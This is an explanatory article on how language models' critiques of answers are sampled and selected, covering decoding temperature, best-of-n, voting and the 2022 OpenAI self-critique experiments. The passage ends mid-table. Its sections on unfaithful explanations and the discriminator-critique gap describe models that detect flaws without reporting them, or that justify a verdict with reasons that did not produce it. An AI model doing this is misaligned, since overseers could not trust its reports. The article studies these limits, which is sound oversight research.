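# Sampling and Selecting Model-Written Critiques and Error Explanations

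## How a model writes a critique, and how one is chosen from many

In research on large language models, a critique is a text that points out a flaw in an answer. The answer may be a summary, a computer program, a proof or a reply to a question, and either a person or another model may write the critique. A self-critique is a model's critique of its own answer. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Researchers want models to have this skill because critiques can help people check work they would struggle to check alone, and can serve as a signal for training the model that wrote the answer.

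A model given the same critique request twice will usually write two different critiques, and one may be much better than the other. Several methods therefore sample many critiques and then choose among, combine or filter them. The value of these methods depends on how much better the chosen critique is than the one a user would get from a single request. It is harder to tell whether selection can also reveal flaws that a model detects but doesn't mention, or the actual reasons for its output.

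### Greedy decoding, temperature and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, the token joins the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole critique y in response to a prompt x is therefore a product:

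p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle it gives the same text each time. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's raw score zᵢ by T before converting the scores to probabilities:

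pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a critique has begun "The mistake is in the", and at temperature 1 the model gives "pricing" a probability of 0.6, "division" 0.3 and "rounding" 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "pricing" approaches 1. Always choosing the most likely word in this way is called greedy decoding.

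Sampled critiques diverge because ordinary sampling never revises a token after drawing it, and every later token depends on it. A single early token can therefore determine what the whole critique is about. For example, once the model has written "division", the most likely continuation is a sentence about what is wrong with the division, even if nothing is.

Raising the temperature adds useful variety only up to a point. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts typical defaults between 0.6 and 1.0 and tests thirteen small open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six of them scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower on a multiple-choice test at 1.3 than at 0.7. Their scores fell because the text ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer, not because they chose wrong options more often. Some of the text began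 sensibly and then turned into strings of unrelated words. Each task had only 50 questions, so the exact figures are rough, but a pool of critiques that broke down in this way would be varied and useless.

### Four critiques of one answer

In one problem from Luo and colleagues' prompts, six children and two adults pay a total of $50 to go to the circus. A child's ticket costs half as much as an adult's, and the problem asks for the price of a child's ticket. PaLM-2-L, a Google model, divided $50 by eight people to get $6.25 for an adult, halved that, and answered $3.12. The right answer is $5, because six half-price tickets and two full-price ones cost as much as five adult tickets, so an adult ticket is $10.

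Suppose a model samples four critiques of this answer. The pricing critique below follows the one in Luo and colleagues' prompt, and the other three are made up.

- Pricing: "The answer splits $50 evenly over eight people, although children pay half price."
- Rounding: "Half of $6.25 is $3.125, and the answer drops the last digit."
- Division: "$50 divided by 8 is $6.50, so the second step is wrong."
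- Vague: "The reasoning does not fully take the conditions of the problem into account."

The pricing critique identifies the mistake that makes the answer wrong. The rounding critique is correct but trivial. The division critique reports a flaw that doesn't exist, since $50 divided by 8 is $6.25. The vague critique isn't false, but it is not specific enough to help anyone fix the answer.

### If there is only one output

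The natural baseline for any selection method is a single output, from either greedy decoding or one random draw, and the choice between them matters considerably. Song, Wang and colleagues compared the two on seven benchmarks in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (NAACL 2025). For each question, they generated one greedy output and between 16 and 128 samples at temperature 1.0, then compared the greedy score with the samples' average score.

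Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most tasks, and the gap was widest in programming. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, solved 58.5% of the problems in HumanEval with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% with sampling. GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model, solved 89.6% with greedy decoding and an average of 84.1% with sampling. Most of the models did slightly better with sampling on AlpacaEval, a set of fairly easy open-ended requests. Song and colleagues suggested that the kind and difficulty of the tasks explain this exception, but said they did not know the underlying principle.

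None of the seven benchmarks tests critiques, and it is hard to infer by analogy whether greedy decoding or sampling would work better for them. A critique is like a mathematics problem in that the flaw either exists or does not, and like an open-ended request in that many wordings and several choices of flaw may be acceptable. One of the study's examples shows how much its grading differs from grading explanations. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class. The answer is four, because he must attend six. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered four under greedy decoding, while 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. But the greedy response calculated a price of $6 per class and then subtracted that 6 from 10. The benchmark counted this as a success because the final number was right, though a good critic would have objected to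 the reasoning.

The advantage of greedy decoding is also less general than it looked with the chat models of 2024. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, can fall into loops under greedy decoding. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. On competition mathematics at temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%, and QwQ-32B in 4%. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops, but the weaker models still wrote longer chains than they needed.

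Smaller checks comparing greedy decoding with sampling gave mixed results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B did better on mathematics with greedy decoding than at temperature 0.6 (66.7% against 60.0%), while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did slightly worse with greedy decoding on a logic task (95.0% against 97.2%). In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 13.9% at temperature 1.0 on a task that requires a tree-structured expression to stay intact when converted to text and back. A claim that selection beats greedy decoding should therefore name the model and the task. It is usually a stronger claim than saying that selection beats the average sample.

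### Ways of choosing

Call whatever does the choosing the selector. The most common arrangement is best-of-n: draw n critiques, have a scoring model rate each, and keep the one with the highest rating. In symbols, with u for the scoring model and H for the pool,

ŷ = argmax over y in H of u(y)

The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a text. To choose well among the circus critiques, it would have to do the division itself, or at least treat the claim about $6.50 as doubtful, and then score a critique that points out the serious flaw above one that points out the trivial flaw.

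Majority voting uses only each critique's final verdict that the answer is correct or incorrect. The pricing, division and vague critiques presumably end with "incorrect" and the rounding critique with "correct apart from a digit", so the answer is judged incorrect by three votes to one. This is the right outcome, but one of the three votes rests on a mistake that does not exist, and the user cannot learn from the vote alone what is wrong. Luo and colleagues combined voting with self-critique. They sampled 64 answers to each mathematics problem, had the model discard those it judged wrong, and took the most frequent of the rest. They applied the check only where the samples disagreed enough. Compared with plain voting, this raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. These gains are small, and the models are now three years old.

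A stricter rule makes sense when a missed error is worse than a false alarm. The any-objection rule rejects an answer if at least one of several independent checks reports an error. It catches more errors than a vote does, but it also lets the division critique alone cause a correct solution to be rejected. The balance between these two effects depends on how likely each is, which is clearest in the checking of mathematical proofs.

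Step-by-step search chooses between partial critiques as the model writes them. The system samples several possible next passages, scores the unfinished critiques, keeps the most promising and continues from there, so it can drop a claim such as "The mistake is in the division" before the model builds an argument on it. The drawback is that the scorer has to judge a critique that may not have reached its main point. Beam search, an older related method, keeps the partial texts to which the model itself gives the highest probability, which are not necessarily the best ones. It does not seem to help. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, ran it with ten partial texts at a time on five Llama models and found that it scored on average half a point lower than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0.

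Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the output that agrees best with the other samples. A comparison model u(y, y′) rates candidate y as if candidate y′ were a reference answer. Each candidate's score is its average rating over the pool:

ŷ = argmax over y in H of (1/n) Σⱼ u(y, y⁽ʲ⁾)

The reasoning is that judge models are much more reliable when they have a reference to compare with, but none is available at the moment of use, so the method uses the other samples instead. With 30 candidates and a 7-billion-parameter judge called Prometheus, the method beat greedy decoding by 3.6 points on average on AlpacaEval 2.0, while best-of-n with the same judge gained 1.7. The method takes more computation, since 30 candidates need 870 comparisons, while best-of-n needs 30 ratings.

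These tests used general requests, and the method may work less well for critiques. If most samples report the same real flaw, selecting by agreement will find it. But a critique that spots a flaw the others miss will score badly because few samples agree with it. The vague critique of the circus answer might score fairly well, since it contradicts none of the others.

Finally, a person can read the whole set. A reader of all four critiques can check the division in a few seconds, set the rounding aside and act on the pricing. They can also combine critiques, whereas most automatic selectors return only one. Reading them all takes attention, which model-written critiques were supposed to save, so this method suits pools of perhaps four or eight, not a hundred.

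### A good critique in the pool, and a selector that knows it

Every one of these methods can fail in two places. The pool may contain no good critique, or the selector may pass over the one it contains. The chance of ending up with a good critique is the product

P(pool contains a good one) × P(selector picks a good one, given that the pool contains one)

and the two factors go by the names of pool coverage and selector accuracy. If each sample independently has a probability p of being good, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1, a single sample succeeds 10% of the time, a pool of eight contains a good critique 57% of the time and a pool of twenty 88%. If the selector then finds it in half of those cases, the eight samples yield 28%.

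Assuming a constant p is optimistic. Luo and colleagues found that critics judged answers less accurately on questions where the model's own answers were most uncertain, so p tends to be low where a critique would be most useful. On questions built around popular misconceptions, self-critiques by PaLM-2 models of every size were about as accurate as guessing. They think this is probably because the false belief behind the answer also spoils the critique. Drawing more samples doesn't help when p is practically zero.

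Song and colleagues separated the two factors in a best-of-n experiment, though again with answers rather than critiques. They sampled responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used two reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX, to choose among them. For comparison, they added an "oracle" that always picks the best response in the pool and so measures coverage.

| Benchmark | Largest pool | Greedy | Average sample | Chosen by the two reward models | Chosen by the oracle |
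|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 16 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 30.0 and 31.2 | 41.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 32 | 47.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 and 63.9 | 90.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 128 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 84.2 and 85.7 | 98.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 128 | 58.5 | 31.8 | 60.4 and 62.2 | 92.1 |

Selection by a reward model clearly helps on school mathematics. In programming, it roughly doubles the average sample's score but beats a single greedy output by only two to four points. The pool contains correct programs for 92% of the problems, but the selector fails to pick one for most of them. The oracle column somewhat overstates the model's ability, because some samples are right by chance. Thirty-two attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right letter by luck. Similarly, a critic that names enough different flaws will eventually name a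 real one, but this helps only if something can distinguish the real flaw from the false ones.

Wu and colleagues give an example of poor selection. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, they used best-of-n, with a judge called JudgeLM-7b rating each of 30 samples. The selected responses averaged 0.01 points below greedy decoding. Using the same judge to compare the samples with one another raised the average by 0.22 points.

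### Over-optimisation

Raising n to compensate for a weak selector also gives the selector more chances to overrate a text. Best-of-n picks the text with the highest score, which may be high because the text is good or because the selector overrates it. The more texts there are to choose from, the more extreme the overrating can be. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Among eight samples, the true quality of the highest-scoring one will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and its score will overstate that quality by the same amount. Among 128 samples, both figures rise to about 1.8 standard deviations. The larger pool yields a better sample, but its score rises by about twice as much as its quality.

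In the more harmful form, true quality falls as n grows, because the highest scores come mostly from scoring errors. If raters tend to like specific, confident critiques, a scorer trained on their ratings will give top marks to a specific, confident account of a flaw that does not exist. A pool of a thousand critiques very probably contains one of these, while a pool of four may not.

These two studies show a milder effect than the theory predicts. Song and colleagues report that the reward models' choices stopped improving with more samples, although the oracle shows that better answers were available. Wu and colleagues found that gains levelled off at about 20 candidates. A plateau is equally compatible with over-optimisation and with a scorer that is merely noisy. A bad criterion can also make results worse. In the second study, the cruder method of picking the longest of the 30 candidates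 scored 3.5 points below greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### What counts as a good error explanation

So far, "good" has meant several things. A critique is valid if the flaw it reports exists, and complete if it misses no serious flaw. On the circus problem, the pricing critique is both, the rounding critique is valid but seriously incomplete, and the division critique is invalid. A selector that rewards only validity might well choose the rounding critique, since it is as valid as the pricing critique.

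An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what produced the model's output. For example, a model might reject the answer of $3.12 because the problem and its solution, $5, both occurred in its training data, and then write the pricing critique to justify the rejection. The critique would be valid and complete, but it would give a false account of why the model rejected the answer. This hardly matters to someone fixing the arithmetic, but is very important to someone who wants to know whether the model would catch the same mistake in an unfamiliar problem. Checking faithfulness takes experiments on the model's behaviour, because an unfaithful explanation may read just as well as a faithful one.

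Many evaluations do not measure any of this directly. Luo and colleagues sampled each critic eight times per answer at temperature 0.6 and averaged the accuracy of the final verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". They did not grade the analysis that came before it, and defended this choice by citing earlier findings that sound reasoning and correct conclusions tend to go together. But under that measure, the vague critique and the division critique would each have received full marks.

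When researchers grade the flaws themselves, they usually report precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critique reports. The circus answer has two real flaws, the even split and the dropped digit. The pricing critique alone has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Pooling all four critiques raises recall to 100% and lowers precision to two thirds, not counting the vague critique, which identifies no specific flaw. Pooling generally raises recall and lowers precision, since each added critique may report a missed flaw or an invented one.

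Both numbers depend on decisions that a reader should look for. If only serious flaws count, the recall of the same pricing critique rises from 50% to 100%. Measuring recall also requires a full list of the real flaws, which a tester has only after experts have thoroughly examined the answer or after planting the flaws on purpose.

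## Summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiments with eight critiques per answer

In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI published the first full study of sampled critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to find flaws in summaries, showed people up to eight critiques of each summary, and had the models choose among their own critiques before rewriting an answer. The results are dated, since OpenAI fine-tuned these GPT-3-style models only on human examples, and a current model would presumably write much better critiques. The design still matters because it includes simple versions of two ways to use a pool of critiques: showing a person the whole set, and having a scoring model keep one.

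The task was topic-based summarisation, which means summarising one aspect of a text. Labellers paid hourly by OpenAI wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. One question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king. The model's answer was a medieval kingdom, and one critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game (the kingdom is in Minecraft). Anyone can check a critique like this by reading the passage. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's short account of the work, acknowledges that people do not find the task hard and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. This limits how large an effect any help could show.

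### One model for every task

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on human examples of five tasks:

- Answering: write the summary that a question asks for.
- Critiqueability: say yes or no to whether an answer contains a flaw.
- Critique: describe a flaw in the answer.
- Helpfulness: say yes or no to whether a given critique is valid and helpful.
- Refinement: write a better answer, either to address a critique ("conditional") or from the old answer alone ("direct").

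OpenAI used the same model to write answers and critiques so that both tasks would draw on the same knowledge. With separate models, a missing critique might only mean that the critic model had less knowledge than the answer model.

Labellers produced the training examples in rounds, first writing questions and answers. They then criticised answers from a model trained on that first batch, and an answer counted as flawless if the labeller found nothing to criticise. Finally, they judged between eight and sixteen model-written critiques of each answer. For topic-based summaries, this produced 41,724 examples for training the selector to judge critiques and 15,277 for training the critic to write them.

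The two yes-or-no tasks supply the scores. The researchers did not have the model write its verdict and leave it at that. They took the probabilities that it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next token and computed

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.63 and "No" 0.27, with the other 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7. The score can rank critiques that would all get a plain "Yes", such as one at 0.7 and another at 0.99. It is called the helpfulness score on the helpfulness task and the critiqueability score on the critiqueability task. Best-of-n selection of critiques uses the helpfulness score.

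Both scores are predictions of labellers' judgements. A high helpfulness score means that a labeller would probably accept the critique, but the flaw may still not be real, and the score indicates little about how serious it is. The model also produces a critique even of a perfect summary, because the prompt contains both the question of whether anything is wrong with the answer and the reply "Yes". To avoid this, a user can check the critiqueability score first and request a critique only if it is high.

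### Eight critiques on the labeller's screen

In the main experiment, labellers had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. The passages were longer than those in training, so that the help could make more of a difference. Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six labellers worked on each question, so that every answer had one reader with help and one without.

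Assisted labellers saw critiques from the study's best model, one sampled at each of the temperatures 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The software removed duplicates and listed all the rest in order of helpfulness score, with the scores shown next to them. Labellers chose which critiques to use, and could adopt one with a single click and then edit it.

Labellers found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. On model-written answers, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without critiques, and seeing critiques lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the flaws they listed came from the critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Minor flaws and omissions from the summaries accounted for most of the increase, but labellers also reported more major and critical flaws.

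These counts can't distinguish careful readers from credulous ones, because a labeller who accepts every critique will also report more flaws. The deliberately misleading answers avoid this problem, because their writers knew what was wrong with them and checked whether the other labellers had found it. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference of 18 points is about two and a half times its standard error. That is fairly good evidence that the critiques helped.

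The writers of the misleading answers also judged whether each reported flaw was valid. They accepted 71% of the flaws that assisted labellers reported and 73% of those from unassisted labellers. Assistance therefore hardly changed precision, while it raised the number of valid critiques per answer from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 per answer to about 0.39. The trade is good if someone downstream can dismiss a bad critique in a few seconds, but worse if every reported flaw leads to a laborious revision.

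Listing flaws is also a different task from judging which answer is better, which is the kind of judgement reward models usually learn from. Saunders and colleagues had started with that harder test. They asked labellers to compare answers and used the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the standard. Human-written critiques made a single labeller significantly more accurate. The improvements from model-written critiques were small and within the noise, and the researchers gave up on the set-up because it needed too much labelling. In an Alignment Forum post, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team says the clearest thing to measure here would be how critiques affect the speed and accuracy of human evaluation. The former colleague calls the study "a promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration.

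Later experiments have looked more closely at whether people accept bad help. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, and analysed the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least sure of its verdict. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, without lowering their accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker had judged wrongly. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did worse on those sentences than raters working alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3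 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

The steady share of valid critiques suggests that the 2022 display mostly did not mislead people in the same way, even though a critique with a score beside it is closer to a verdict than to a piece of evidence. This may be because labellers could check a claim about a short text by looking at the text. Saunders and colleagues also tried adding supporting quotations from the passage, which saved labellers a little under a minute but had no effect on the number of flaws found. Simply highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

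### Four critiques or eight

Earlier in the project, Saunders and colleagues had varied the size of the set. The margins are again one standard error.

| Critiques shown | Flaws the labeller reported per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 ± 0.31 |
| Four | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 ± 0.27 |
| Eight | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.27 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 reported flaws and the next four added another 0.25, so the benefit had not levelled off by eight. The longer list did not visibly slow labellers down. Those with four critiques were slightly quicker than those with none, but by little more than the margin of error. In the main experiment, each additional flaw reported was associated with about one extra minute of work, and assistance made no difference to the time once the researchers controlled for this. The Alignment Forum post describes this control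 for time as less than satisfying. Labellers could take as long as they liked, and the study does not show what unassisted labellers would have found with a few more minutes and a reason to keep looking.

The table also shows only how many flaws labellers reported. Nobody checked whether these flaws were valid, although the writers of the misleading answers did so in the main experiment. No group saw the same critiques in random order, so it is unknown how much the helpfulness score contributed to these results.

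The experiments also didn't test assistance from one good critique. The critique sampled at temperature 0.0 was always among the eight, but no group of labellers saw it alone, and none saw only the highest-scoring critique. The assistance results therefore compare a sorted set of critiques with no assistance, and don't show how much of the benefit a single greedy critique would have provided with an eighth as many samples. The closest evidence comes from an appendix experiment that used people's judgements of critiques to choose between answers. A critique selected from eight worked better than an unselected one, and reading all eight worked better still.

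### What the helpfulness score picks

Saunders and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen answers with the model's critiques of each, the helpfulness scores and a human verdict on every critique. For each answer, they sampled eight critiques at the same nonzero temperature they had used for the answer, then removed duplicates.

One answer describes the tension in a story about a couple who have had an accident. It claims the tension has two layers, one in the reader's uncertainty about the accident and one between the couple, where the man wants to "oil up the conversation" and the woman is holding on to "blunt anger". The critiques of this answer, in paraphrase, were as follows.

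| Critique | Helpfulness score | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the story suggests that the woman is holding on to anger | 0.917 | Helpful |
| The story does not mention that the man wants to ease the conversation | 0.886 | Not helpful |
| The answer misrepresents the text | 0.726 | Not helpful |
| The answer describes the tension poorly and leaves out necessary details | 0.687 | Not helpful |
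| The story has only one layer of tension | 0.414 | Helpful |
| The answer doesn't really capture the couple's relationship | 0.414 | Not helpful |
| The answer doesn't mention why the flat tyre matters | 0.088 | Not helpful |
| The man is the one holding on to anger | 0.059 | Not helpful |

Best-of-eight selection works here, returning one of the two critiques that the labeller found helpful. A random pick would have had a one-in-four chance of doing so. But the rest of the ranking is poor. The second critique scores almost the same as the first and makes the same kind of objection, that something in the answer is not in the story, yet the labeller rejected it. The complaint that the answer "misrepresents the text", which names no particular flaw, scores far above the other helpful critique. If the model had not sampled the first critique, the selector would have returned an unhelpful one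 with a score of 0.886, even though a helpful one was still in the pool.

In eight of the ten samples, the labeller had marked the top-scoring critique as helpful. A random pick from each pool would have been helpful about 52% of the time. Nine of the ten pools contained a helpful critique, so the selector chose wrongly only once when a helpful one was available. That pool was for a one-word answer about how a character died. An unhelpful critique scored highest at 0.311, while the two helpful ones scored 0.223 and 0.126. The pool with no helpful critiques was for an answer with a critiqueability score of 0.178, the lowest of the ten, and the sensible choice for that answer would have been not to ask for a critique.

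Ten samples is a small number, and the human judgments are inconsistent. For a story about a world with an eight-day week, the labeller accepted a critique that the answer could mention a group called the Transitioners, but rejected two others that made nearly the same point. When labellers ranked critiques of the same answer, they agreed only about 75% of the time. A selector trained on such labels will look worse than it is in some cases and better in others.

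The bigger problem is that a helpful critique can be trivial. One of the ten answers summarises why Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wanted a narrower view of human rights. All five critiques left after duplicates were removed are about the spelling of "principals". The selector correctly chose the one that corrects it to "principles", and the labeller marked this as helpful, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the summary is fair to Pompeo. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their helpfulness score favoured nit-picking over severe flaws, and proposed training a model to score severity instead.

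The sample also shows that eight critiques may cover fewer than eight distinct flaws, because removing exact duplicates leaves paraphrases in place. In a set about the family of Noël Oakeshott, four of the eight critiques are slightly different wordings of the same request for her children's names.

### Rewriting an answer to address a critique

In the refinement experiment, the model chooses the critique instead of the labeller. It writes an answer, selects one of its own critiques by best-of-n, and writes a new answer that addresses it. Since rewriting a perfect answer can only make it worse, the model then compares the two versions by critiqueability score and can keep the original. The measure of success is how often the final version beats the original in a comparison, so 50% means no improvement.

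The experiments had two main controls. In one, the model rewrote the answer without a critique. In the other, it wrote eight answers from scratch and kept the one with the lowest critiqueability score.

For the largest models, rewriting from a critique appeared to beat direct rewriting when the model had chosen the critique by best-of-n, but a single random critique gave no clear advantage. Drawing more critiques seemed to improve the rewrites further, though Saunders and colleagues call the results noisy. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of rewriting, and they used critiques especially badly when they could not keep the original answer. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws* reports a win rate of about 60% and calls it suggestive of good critiques but too small to be decisive.

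Every answer, critique and rewrite in this experiment was sampled at temperature 0.5. The experiment therefore compares a selected critique with one random draw and does not directly test greedy decoding. Saunders and colleagues believed that 0.5 was close to the best temperature for a single output on all of these tasks, which would make the random draw a fair baseline, but they did not publish a comparison with temperature 0. If greedy critiques beat the average sampled one, as greedy answers often did in tests by Song and colleagues, the gain from selection would be smaller when measured against a greedy critique.

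One printed example concerns an article on a 1997 cricket tournament, the Singer Akai Cup. The original summary named the host city and the three teams. A random critique pointed out that it omitted the tournament's format, and the rewrite explained the format. The best-of-eight critique asked for the winner, and the rewrite added that Sri Lanka won. This is arguably the more important omission, so the selector did its job. But the direct rewrite, with no critique to guide it, added exactly the same sentence about Sri Lanka. (The researchers printed only cases where a labeller preferred all three rewrites to the original, so the examples cannot show how often rewriting fails.)

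The main comparison also put direct rewrites at a disadvantage, because the model got eight attempts at a critique and only one at a direct rewrite. When Saunders and colleagues had it write eight direct rewrites and keep the one with the lowest critiqueability score, the result looked at least as good as rewriting from a selected critique. Choosing among eight fresh answers, which takes roughly as much computation as sampling eight critiques, was also competitive. The advantage of the chosen critique may therefore have come largely from selecting among several samples. Later researchers tested this possibility by comparing repair methods that used equal amounts of computation.

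A plausible reason why choosing among finished rewrites would work better is that a selected critique still has to go through a rewrite that nobody has selected, and that rewrite can introduce its own errors. In another printed example, the task is to give the opposing views in an article about Muriel Bowser, the mayor of Washington. The random critique and the best-of-eight critique differ by one word, and both say that the summary leaves out Trump's views. Both rewrites report a threat that Trump had made, but the one from the selected critique also credits him with the opinion that the mayor was trying to appease white liberals, which the original summary had attributed to the local chapter of Black Lives Matter.

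## Flaws a model detects but does not explain

The critiqueability score does not identify specific flaws, but it did well in the refinement experiments and may reflect flaws that never appear in the model's critiques. Saunders and colleagues tested this by measuring the discriminator-critique gap, which is how far the model's ability to detect that an answer is flawed exceeds its ability to describe the flaw. If the gap is large, people who rely on the critiques will miss problems that the model can detect.

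### Putting verdicts and critiques on one scale

A probability and a sentence of criticism are hard to compare directly. Saunders and colleagues therefore used each of them to choose between two answers to the same question, and measured the quality of the chosen answer. This gave them three figures:

- Generation (G): the average quality of the model's answers, with no selection.
- Discrimination (D): the quality of the answer with the lower critiqueability score.
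- Critique (C): the quality of the answer that comes off better under criticism. The model writes one critique of each answer, and a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. An invalid critique counts as the least severe.

Suppose the model writes two summaries of a story. One deserves 6 out of 7, and the other deserves 4 because it confuses two characters. G is the average, 5. The model gives the good summary a critiqueability score of 0.3 and the bad one 0.7, so discrimination picks the good summary and D is 6. The model's critique of the good summary is that it leaves out the name of a village, which is true but minor. Its critique of the bad summary is that it gets the ending wrong, which is false. The human judge dismisses this critique, sees no other flaw in the bad summary, and prefers it, so C is 4. The model rated the bad summary as likely to be flawed,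 but its critique did not mention the confused characters.

If, over many such pairs, discrimination picks the better summary 80% of the time and critique picks it 65% of the time, D is 5.6 and C is 5.3, so the discriminator-critique gap is 0.3 points.

Saunders and colleagues also expressed the results as win rates against an unselected answer. If a method picks the better of two answers with probability q, its win rate against a random member of the same pair is 1/4 + q/2, because half the time the random member is the chosen answer, which counts as a tie. Random choice therefore scores 50% and perfect choice 75%. In the example, discrimination scores 65% and critique 57.5%. Results above chance span only 25 points, which makes small gaps hard to measure.

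A discriminator can get many yes-or-no verdicts right by learning which questions are hard, since answers to hard questions usually contain flaws. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem, because knowing how hard the question is doesn't help the discriminator choose between them.

### Which tasks showed a gap

Besides summaries, the study used four synthetic tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

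- Addition of two six-digit numbers. A critique names a wrong digit and gives the correct one.
- 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique names a clause that fails.
- Alphabetising a list. A critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order.
- RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about a passage. A critique names a wrongly answered question and gives the right choice.

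Both discrimination and critique beat the average answer on all of these tasks, except where a model could not do the task at all. The discriminator-critique gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, and negative for addition and RACE. An appendix also lists alphabetising as negative, but the main results do not. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the weakest of the five models to the strongest. It may have narrowed with model size on most of the synthetic tasks, but RACE showed the opposite trend.

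OpenAI's summary, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, concludes that the models detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, was less concerned in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he called the gap "surprisingly small" and reported that the team had since struggled to find a clean example of it, either in toy tasks or in a set of programs built for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew. Both readings fit the data, which show a modest gap on one realistic task and no sign that scale alone removes it.

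The negative gaps, where a model seems to explain more flaws than it detects, probably arise because C includes help from a person or a checking program and D does not. For example, a critic might be given two sums, one right and one wrong, and have to name a wrong digit in each. It invents one for the right sum, and the checker rejects that critique. If the critic finds a real wrong digit in the other sum 60% of the time, C picks the right sum in all of those cases and, by guessing, in half of the rest, for a total of 80%. A discriminator that picks correctly 75% of the time would score lower, even though the critic misses 40% of the errors.

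The critic can therefore guess without penalty. Saunders and colleagues expected this advantage to fade as models improve, because judging whether a critique is valid is much easier than finding the flaw, and a strong model should learn to do it. They also suggested that writing a critique might help a model discriminate, just as writing out its reasoning helps it solve problems. A negative gap is thus weak evidence that a model reports everything it detects. The positive gaps are stronger evidence that models detect flaws they don't explain, since critique did worse than discrimination even with the checker's help.

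### More critiques of each answer

If one critique omits a flaw that the model has detected, another sample might include it. Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries by varying the number of critiques and the role of the human judge.

| Version of C | Critiques of each answer | What decides between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| C | One | A person's rating of the critique |
| C₈ | The one with the highest helpfulness score out of eight | A person's rating of that critique |
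| C_h8 | All eight | A person's rating of the most severe critique |
| C_m | One | The critique's helpfulness score |
| C_m8 | The one with the highest helpfulness score out of eight | That critique's helpfulness score |

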